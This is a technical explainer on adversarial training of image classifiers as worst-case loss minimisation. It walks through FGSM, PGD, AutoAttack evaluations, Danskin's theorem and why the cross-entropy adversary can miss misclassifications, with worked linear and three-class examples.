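# Adversarial training as worst-case loss minimisation, and its limits as a proxy for task performance

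## Adversarial examples, losses and the task a classifier is for

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within set limits, to make the model fail. It responds to a weakness in image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes neural networks that label ordinary photographs well but mislabel the same photographs after changes that the human eye cannot detect. Adversarial training adds such altered photographs to the training data, each with the original photograph's label.

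*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates adversarial training as a search for the model parameters that minimise the worst-case loss, which is the average, over inputs, of the highest loss that any permitted alteration of the input can cause. The goal is a model that gives right answers in use, and several substitutions separate the worst-case loss from that goal.

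### Probabilities, losses and errors

A classifier takes an input x, for instance an image stored as a long list of pixel values, and assigns it to one of K classes. A neural network first computes a score z for each class (the scores go by the name of logits) and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. If the correct class is y, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, which depends only on p_y, the probability the model gives to y. The loss is 0.11 when p_y is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Because the loss has no upper bound, one confident mistake can add more to the total than dozens of good answers.

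The goal of training is a low average loss over the data distribution, the source of the inputs and their labels. Nobody can compute that average, so the training algorithm uses a finite training set. It computes how the average loss on a batch of examples would change with each parameter, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that loss, and repeats.

Most users want to know how often a classifier is wrong. The 0-1 error measures this by scoring each prediction 1 if the class is wrong and 0 if it is right. Gradient methods cannot minimise it directly because a tiny change to the parameters usually changes no predictions, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Even for classifiers that only draw a straight boundary between two classes, finding the boundary with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on every dataset. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues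 (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, give this hardness as the reason practitioners use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easy to reduce.

Cross-entropy is a reasonable surrogate for the 0-1 error. If a prediction is wrong, the correct class got a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least 1 with logarithms in base 2. The average loss is therefore at least as large as the error rate. *Supervised Classification* (2017) gives the general version of this argument, which is that reducing an upper bound on the number of training errors lowers the limit on how many there can be. Consistency is a stronger property. Roughly, *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) defines a surrogate as consistent if any sequence of classifiers that drives the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives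 the 0-1 error to its minimum.

Consistency in this sense assumes a family of models rich enough to contain the best possible classifier. Ben-David and colleagues construct a case where that assumption fails badly. In a version with 100 points on a line, there is one positive point at −1, one negative point at +1, 49 positive points at +0.01 and 49 negative points at −0.01. A boundary at zero, with positive to the right, gets two points wrong. But the linear model with the lowest logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) points the other way and gets 98 wrong. Those 98 points lie so close to the boundary that misclassifying each one raises the loss only slightly, while getting the two distant points right lowers it much more. A neural network could fit all 100 points, so we should not expect one to fail this badly. The mechanism is still general, because the surrogate adds up the sizes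 of the mistakes while the 0-1 error only counts them.

### Small changes that flip the answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda, which Goodfellow and colleagues gave to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images, reports that GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person sees no difference between the two images. The cross-entropy loss on the correct label rose from 0.55 to at least about 5.

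Training computes how the loss changes with the parameters for a fixed image. To make the altered copy, Goodfellow and colleagues instead held the parameters fixed and computed how the loss changes with each pixel value. They then moved every pixel value by 0.007 in whichever direction raised the loss. That amount corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Their explanation of why such small changes are enough starts from a linear score, a weighted sum of n pixel values. If each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of values, even though none of them moves by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so moving each by 8/255 shifts the score by about 96m.

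The figure of 8/255 is the usual limit in this field. Most measurements use CIFAR-10, a dataset of images of that small size in ten classes, whose files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The adversary (normally an algorithm) may move every value by up to 8, so that a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the perturbation set is

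$$B(x) = \{\,x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\}, \qquad \varepsilon = 8/255$$

Here d is the number of pixel values, the infinity norm is the largest change to any one of them, and ε is the budget, the limit on that change. Another common choice is to limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The adversary can then change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

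These budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, takes its budgets from earlier papers, which chose values small enough that the right answer should stay the same for every input in the set. The paper also describes resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

### Measuring accuracy with an adversary present

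Standard accuracy is easy to measure. The evaluator runs the classifier on test images held out from training and calculates the share it labels correctly.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier assigns their original label under every perturbation in B(x). An image counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels even one perturbed version of it. Checking every version is infeasible because each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives roughly 10^3780 permitted images. There is no general shortcut either. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

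Evaluators therefore attack the model by searching B(x) for a misclassified input. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and moves back inside the set whenever a step leaves it. Finding a misclassified input proves that the image is not robust, but finding none may only mean that the search was poor. Counting every image that survives as robust can only overstate the true figure, so an attack gives an upper estimate. Certification methods give a lower estimate by proving, for some images, that no perturbation in the set can succeed. The two estimates are occasionally close. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports on one classifier of handwritten digits with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, for which the paper's attacks gave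 an upper estimate of 93.96%.

Usually nobody has a proof that tight, and weak attacks have made many models look more robust than they are. One cause of weak attacks is the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in and finds no adversarial example, even if one exists. A model by Atzmon and colleagues had scores large enough to cause this. It classified 79.67% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a gradient search on the cross-entropy, but only 40.22% once Croce and Hein added other searches.

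Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune:

- a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy and halves its own step size when progress stalls
- the same search on a different loss, a ratio of score differences that rescaling leaves unchanged, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction
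- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores and no gradients at all

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models with no random component. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues dropped only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. A model by Pang and colleagues, with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, classified 89.48% of images correctly under the first attack and 0.00% under the second.

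Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, but a defence can defeat it without being robust. RobustBench therefore excludes models that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation for each prediction. These features tend to hinder the search for misclassified nearby inputs without removing them. Within such limits the test is still used, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it to measure robustness.

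*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The 98 CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation budget of 8/255 average 87.49% standard accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model reaches 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. It therefore classifies about 18 in every 100 test images correctly in their original form but incorrectly after an adversarial search has altered them.

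### From the task to the number that training lowers

These quantities are all defined without reference to what the classifier is for. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) represents the task with a labelling oracle, O, which assigns each input its correct label or marks it as having none. For handwritten digits, the oracle is human judgement. To label altered digits, Tramèr and colleagues showed them to a group of people and accepted a new label if more than 70% agreed on it.

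The task objective is a low probability that f(x) ≠ O(x), where f(x) is the predicted class, O(x) is the labelling oracle's label, and x is drawn from the inputs the system will receive in use, changed or unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues set a more demanding goal, agreement on every input that the oracle can label, however rare. The difference matters because different systems receive different inputs. A malware detector faces opponents who rewrite their files to evade it, while a program that sorts a biologist's own photographs may never face an adversary.

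The oracle cannot label every altered image during training, because a hundred passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images produce five million of them, too many for people to label. In place of a human, adversarial training uses a rule that, as Goodfellow and colleagues put it, "copies labels from nearby points". This is the first of four substitutions. In the table, x is an original input with label y, and x′ is a changed version of it.

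| What is measured | In symbols | How the step from the row above can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Error against the oracle's label | f(x′) ≠ O(x′) | (the task objective) |
| Error against the original input's label | f(x′) ≠ y | The change may have altered the right answer |
| 0-1 error at the worst point of B(x) | f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x) | A change that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one, and changes outside B(x) count for nothing |
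| Surrogate loss at its worst point | highest −log p_y(x′) in B(x) | A lower loss need not mean fewer errors |
| Loss that the search finds | −log p_y at the point where the search stops | The search may miss the worst point |

The last two steps err in opposite directions. The highest cross-entropy in B(x), again in base 2, is never below the worst 0-1 error, so a low maximum would guarantee few errors. But the value the search finds may be lower than the maximum, so a low search result doesn't guarantee this. The model by Pang and colleagues still classified nine images in ten correctly after the search on the cross-entropy, but every one of those images had a misclassified neighbour within the budget. The table also omits a substitution common to all machine learning, the use of a finite training set in place of the data distribution.

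Training can use the neighbours of an input in two main ways. Adversarial training searches B(x) for the input with the highest loss and adjusts the model towards giving the original label there. The alternative adds a penalty that grows as the model's output for a neighbour of x moves away from its output for x.

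## The min-max objective and how it is optimised

Mądry and colleagues write the objective of adversarial training as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In the formula, L(θ, x+δ, y) is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, of a network with parameters θ when the input is x+δ and the label is y. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel value. S is the set of permitted perturbations, and B(x) is the set of inputs x+δ that they produce. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted δ can cause on x. The expectation E averages these maxima over the data distribution D, and the outer minimum is the lowest value of that average over all θ.

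The maximum is inside the minimum, so the adversary knows θ and chooses δ separately for each input. The label y does not depend on δ. If S contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Every set used here contains zero, so the worst-case loss on an input is never lower than the ordinary loss.

Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1945 about decision procedures that minimise the maximum risk. Wald took the maximum over the possible states of the world, because the statistician does not know which one is true. Robust optimisation applies the same idea to uncertain data. As *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) describes it, the modeller assumes that the errors in the data lie within a fixed uncertainty set, without assigning them probabilities, and looks for the solution that does best in the worst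 case. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, give the version for linear regression, where the worst case is taken over noise in the measured inputs, which need not come from an attacker.

### The linear case in full

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the input values. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)) with the natural logarithm, falls as the margin grows, so the perturbation that maximises the loss is the one that minimises the margin.

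A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum of terms y·w_i·δ_i. If no δ_i may exceed ε in size, each term is at least −ε|w_i|, and the adversary reaches that value by setting δ_i = −ε·y·sign(w_i). Adding up the terms gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst-case loss is the logistic loss at this reduced margin. No search remains, and the min-max problem has become an ordinary minimisation.

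If w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1, and the budget is the only limit on the input values, then each unit of budget reduces the margin by 3, the sum of the weights' absolute values.

| Budget ε | Worst input in B(x) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 1.1) | −0.3 | 0.85 |

The margin reaches zero at a budget of 1.5/3 = 0.5, so at 0.6 it is negative and the classifier gets the perturbed input wrong. An image gives the adversary far more values to change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% at a budget of 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

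The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but here it is subtracted from the margin inside the loss. If the example above had a margin of 10, a budget of 0.3 would reduce it to 9.1 and raise the loss by less than 0.0001, whereas weight decay would add the full penalty however wide the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this difference in practice when they trained a neural network to classify handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% training error.

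In a related problem, minimising the worst-case loss does amount to ordinary training plus a penalty on the weights. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) proves this for linear classifiers trained on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), when no straight boundary separates the two classes and the adversary has a single budget to spread over the whole training set. The norm used to limit the adversary determines the penalty. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), a Euclidean limit on the perturbations corresponds to the standard support vector machine, and a limit on the largest change corresponds to a penalty on ‖w‖₁.

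In some cases, training on the worst-case loss eventually leads to the same classifier as ordinary training. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, study linear classifiers with a Euclidean budget, on data that a straight boundary can separate. Ordinary gradient descent slowly approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. Salehi and Hassibi prove that gradient descent on the worst-case loss approaches the same boundary if every point has the same budget and that budget is smaller than the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. The two methods approach different boundaries when some points have larger budgets than others.

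### The one-step method as a linearised search

A deep network has no such formula for the inner maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues approximate it by treating the loss as a straight line near x:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

Maximising the right-hand side is the same linear problem as before, with the gradient in place of the weights. The solution moves every pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues altered the panda photograph. They called this the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient computation per image.

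They then trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on the altered image, recomputing the alterations as the network changed. On MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, the error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

The approximation is good close to x and gets worse further away, because a network's loss is not linear in its input. The loss can therefore be low at the point the one-step method picks and high elsewhere in B(x).

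### Projected gradient descent and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single large step with several small ones, recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside B(x) to the nearest point inside. The training loop below uses their settings for CIFAR-10, in units of the 0-to-255 colour scale.

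1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point in its B(x), at most 8 away from the original in any pixel value.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into B(x).
5. Carry out steps 3 and 4 seven times in all.
6. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the parameters, using the original labels, and take a small step that lowers it.

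For this kind of budget, the projection clips each pixel value to the allowed range around its original value. If a step takes a pixel from an original 120 up to 129, the projection resets it to 128. A second clip keeps values between 0 and 255. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) proves that the two clips give the exact projection in either order. With a Euclidean budget, applying the two projections in sequence generally does not give the exact result.

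"Descent" is still used to name the search, though it is an odd name because the search increases the loss. Cevher (2023) calls the name incorrect in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at the Swiss university EPFL.

The main practical drawback is the extra computation. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, point out that every step of the adversary takes a backward pass through the network to compute a gradient. Seven steps plus the parameter update make eight backward passes per batch, where ordinary training needs one. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps, which makes 41 passes. They did not restart the search within a batch, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

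### Why the update can ignore the search

Step 6 treats the altered image as fixed data, although the search would have produced a different image if the parameters had been slightly different. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this a limitation of their method. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient contains no information about how the perturbation will change when the parameters are updated.

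Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the response does not matter. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ in S. Suppose that S is compact (closed and bounded, for the sets used here), that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ together. Then the slope of φ in any direction h is

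$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

where S*(θ) is the set of perturbations that reach the maximum. If only one perturbation δ* does, φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is simply ∇_θ g(θ, δ*). This is exactly what step 6 computes.

At a maximum, small permitted changes to δ cannot raise the loss. When θ moves a little, the adversary can gain by readjusting δ, but as the step in θ gets smaller, that gain shrinks faster than the step. The slope of the worst-case loss with respect to θ therefore depends only on the direct effect of θ.

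This can be checked in the linear example. With ε = 0.3 the worst-case margin is w₁ + 0.5w₂ − 0.3(|w₁| + |w₂|), and at w = (2, −1) its gradient with respect to w is (1 − 0.3, 0.5 + 0.3) = (0.7, 0.8). This vector is the worst input from the table, which is also the gradient of the margin when that input is held fixed. One update with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to about (2.25, −0.72), raising the worst-case margin from 0.6 to 1.0 and lowering the worst-case loss from 0.44 to 0.31. An ordinary training step on the unaltered input would raise the worst-case margin only to 0.8. The adversarial step also reduces ‖w‖₁ slightly, from 3 to 2.96, while the ordinary step increases it to 3.09.

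### Where networks violate the theorem's conditions

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Their loss therefore has kinks where it is not differentiable. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks take up no volume in parameter space and that training will in practice never land on one. This seems a fair answer. Liang and colleagues also state a version of the theorem for functions with kinks, which replaces the gradient at the worst perturbation with a set of generalised gradients. This version requires further regularity conditions and still needs an exact maximum.

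The need for an exact maximum is harder to dismiss, because PGD only finds a point from which small steps no longer help. Liang and colleagues give a simple example. Let the loss be max(θx′, 0)², let x′ range from −1 to 1, and start at θ = 1. The true maximum is at x′ = 1, where the loss is 1. But the slope at x′ = 0 is zero, so a search that reaches that point stays there. The gradient with respect to θ is also zero there, so training stops with the worst-case loss still at 1. A random start makes it unlikely that the search lands exactly on x′ = 0.

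Mądry and colleagues address the general worry by shrinking S to a region in which the point that PGD found is the maximum. The update then lowers the worst-case loss within that region, which is progress against a weaker adversary than the one in the formula. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges more bluntly that the theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training and calls the method a heuristic that has generally worked well.

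Several perturbations can also tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state a corollary that, in this case, a step against the gradient at any one of the maximisers lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves the corollary with a counterexample. The error in the proof is to infer that the worst-case loss must fall against the gradient because it rises along it. At a kink, the loss can rise in both directions. Cevher, a co-author of the counterexample, uses the function max over δ in [−1, 1] of θδ, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step in the direction −1 raises |θ|. The linear classifier has the same kink wherever one of its weights is zero.

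No step could have lowered |θ| at zero, but with two parameters, descending the gradient for one worst-case perturbation can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and their losses have parameter gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step of −t(2, 1) lowers the first loss by 5t but raises the second by t, so the worst-case loss rises no matter how small t is. A small step in the direction (0, −1) would have lowered both losses.

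Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for such a direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method collects several adversarial examples for the same input and finds the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the case above, weights of one third and two thirds give (0, 1), and a step against that vector lowers both losses. In the early stages of training on CIFAR-10, the method gained robustness faster than PGD training for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's outputs over the batch). PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher's summary is that the missing guarantee of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

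Proofs that the whole procedure converges need still stronger assumptions. Seidman and colleagues prove convergence for a variant that saves computation by reusing part of each gradient over several adversary steps, but their proof excludes ReLU units and assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, so it has a single rounded peak in B(x). In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) model training as a game in which the attacker and the learner alternate best responses to each other. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model, although the game has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust. Gradient training takes small steps instead of full best responses, so the proof doesn't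 apply to it directly. The evidence for adversarial training of deep networks is therefore mostly experimental.

### The 2017 experiments

Mądry and colleagues first tested whether PGD finds the worst perturbation. For five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in B(x) and recorded the loss at which each run levelled off. The runs ended at peaks about as far apart as random points in the set, but the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The loss was convex along the straight line between two of these peaks, dipping in the middle, which contradicts Seidman and colleagues' later assumption of a single peak.

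If nearly every run ends at about the same loss, one run per image is enough for training. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients of the loss. They acknowledged that there might be isolated, much higher peaks that gradient searches miss. Ten images are also a small sample. Still, AutoAttack, which includes a search without gradients, later lowered the estimated robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model by only three points.

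Training against a weaker search gave much worse results. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with a budget of 8/255, and measured its accuracy on the test images.

| Training inputs | Unchanged | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| One-step adversarial examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
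| PGD adversarial examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step examples classified them more accurately than unaltered images, but misclassified every image perturbed by PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the one-step method producing a narrow range of perturbations, which a network can learn to recognise. When the allowed perturbations are smaller, the loss is closer to linear, so the one-step method finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable adversary for training.

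Robustness also required larger networks. Keeping whole boxes of inputs on the correct side takes a more complicated boundary than separating only the points at their centres. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify unperturbed images, but under PGD training they predicted the same digit for every image. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss in training. On CIFAR-10, widening the basic network tenfold raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 43.7% to 45.8%, and standard accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%.

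The MNIST results were the strongest. With a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the final network classified 98.8% of unchanged test digits correctly, and 89.3% under the most effective attack, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. The same architecture with ordinary training fell to 6.4% under the one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attack was 45.8%, compared with roughly 75% for today's best model.

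### What a small worst-case loss guarantees

Mądry and colleagues present the objective as a guarantee that no permitted perturbation can fool the network if the loss is small for all of them. A wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms), so if the highest loss on an input is below that figure, no permitted perturbation of it succeeds. Across many inputs, each one that the adversary can make the network misclassify has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69, so an average worst-case loss of 0.07 means that the adversary can succeed on at most about 10% of them. The same limit holds for errors on unchanged inputs, since B(x) contains x.

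The guarantee is useful only when the loss is small. The CIFAR-10 network got 54.2% of test images wrong under the 20-step attack, so its average worst-case loss on the test set was at least 0.38. A loss of that size does not by itself rule out that the adversary can make the network misclassify more than half of the images.

Measured robustness also depends on the search finding the maximum loss. The MNIST network correctly classified 93.2% of test digits under one run of 40-step PGD, the attack used in training, but only 89.3% under a longer attack with restarts. About 4 in every 100 digits had therefore appeared safe only because the first search stopped too early.

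Adversarial training covers only the perturbations in S. The accuracy of the MNIST network drops sharply once the budget goes a little past the 0.3 used in training. The reason may lie in its first layer. Mądry and colleagues found that the network used only three of that layer's 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer does little more than set dark pixels to zero. Almost all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and a cut-off between the two erases changes only up to a certain size. A trained network can also fail when perturbations are limited in a different way. Liang and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. When they instead limited the total size of the pixel changes, with a budget of 1,200, its robust accuracy was 0%.

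The formula keeps the label fixed and doesn't include the probability of each perturbation. We therefore can't infer from a low loss whether a perturbation has changed the right answer or how often it occurs. The highest loss in B(x) is also only an upper bound on the loss at x itself. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack by 42.3 points but lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points. A system that never faces an adversary would have the lower standard accuracy without benefiting from the added robustness.

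## Worst-case loss and worst-case error

A classifier's worst-case error is the share of inputs for which B(x) contains at least one misclassified point, so it equals one minus the robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss instead, which may not minimise the worst-case error even if the search for the worst perturbation is perfect. The classifier may be right at the point in B(x) with the highest loss but wrong at another. Training may also bring the worst-case loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value while the worst-case error stays at twice its own lowest value.

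### The highest loss need not be a mistake

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the adversary in the min-max formula maximises the wrong objective.

1. Robust classification is a game over the 0-1 error. The adversary picks a perturbation that causes a mistake, and the learner picks parameters that prevent one.
2. Gradient methods cannot optimise the 0-1 error, so both players use the cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on it (with logarithms in base 2).
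3. The learner minimises. Lowering an upper bound limits how large the error can be.
4. The adversary maximises. Raising an upper bound does not force the error up, so the perturbation with the highest loss need not cause a mistake.
5. Training on perturbations that cause no mistakes need not make the classifier more robust.

Their example works for any large number of classes. With ten, suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 at some point of B(x), one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is right, but the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. Elsewhere in B(x), the correct class gets 0.49 and a single wrong class gets 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An adversary that maximises the loss picks the first point over the second and so misses the classification error.

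If a prediction is right, the correct class has the highest of K probabilities, which is at least 1/K, so the cross-entropy loss is at most log K. If a prediction is wrong, the loss is at least log 2. For ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore go with either a right or a wrong prediction, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet the range extends to 6.91. For two classes there is no such range. The loss then depends only on the margin and falls as the margin grows, so the point with the highest loss is also the point with the lowest margin, an identity that Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) use in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*.

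The example starts from probabilities, but an actual classifier can show the same mismatch between loss and error within a single B(x). Robey and colleagues give a linear classifier for three classes, whose scores at the point (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and class 1 is correct. The adversary may move the point by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The highest cross-entropy in that disc is 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still right. At about (0.57, −0.43) the loss is only 0.92, but the scores are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier wrongly predicts class 3.

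The cross-entropy depends on the total weight of all the wrong classes, but a mistake occurs when just one wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Moving straight towards (0, −0.2) lowers the correct class's score as fast as possible and keeps the two wrong classes' scores equal. Moving diagonally lowers the correct class's score less, but raises one wrong class's score while lowering the other's.

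### How much of the guarantee survives

If the min-max formula uses a surrogate loss and the search is exact, a maximum loss below log 2 still rules out an adversarial example, however many classes there are. The average worst-case loss divided by log 2 is also an upper bound on the worst-case error, so the learner is still minimising an upper bound on that error, as step 3 requires. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that using a surrogate in the formula "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier.

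The main problems are that the bound becomes less tight and the choice of training points gets worse. When the maximum loss is above log 2, it no longer determines whether an adversarial example exists. For example, if we change the three-class classifier so that classes 2 and 3 always score zero, the highest loss in the disc is still 0.97, at the same point, but every point in the disc is now classified correctly.

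The choice of training points matters because it affects the parameter update. In the original three-class example, the adversary supplies (0, −0.2), whose first coordinate is zero. A gradient step there changes none of the weights on x₁, although those weights let classes 2 and 3 overtake class 1. After a step with a learning rate of 1, the largest lead that a wrong class can gain within the disc falls from 0.13 to 0.05, so an adversarial example still exists.

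### A separate search for each wrong class

The remedy that Robey and colleagues propose is to give the adversary a different function to maximise. Writing z_j(x′) for the score of class j at x′, the adversary looks for

$$\max_{j\neq y}\ \max_{x'\in B(x)}\ \big(z_j(x')-z_y(x')\big)$$

This is the largest lead that any wrong class can gain over the correct class y. If it is positive, the adversary has found a mistake, and if it is negative, B(x) contains none. Maximising the lead is therefore equivalent to maximising the 0-1 error, but the lead changes smoothly enough for gradient methods. The algorithm runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest lead. The learner then lowers the cross-entropy at that point. The adversary and the learner now optimise different functions, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

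An exact search of this kind also gives a bound at least as tight as the previous one. If B(x) contains a mistake, the search returns a misclassified point, whose loss is at least log 2. The loss at the returned point cannot exceed the highest loss in B(x).

In the three-class example, classes 2 and 3 can gain the same lead, at mirror-image points. Robey and colleagues describe a smoothed version of their method that trains on the perturbations for all the wrong classes at once and gives the most weight to those with the largest leads. Here the two points get equal weight. One step with a learning rate of 1 then leaves both wrong classes at least 0.06 behind class 1 everywhere in the disc, so no adversarial examples remain.

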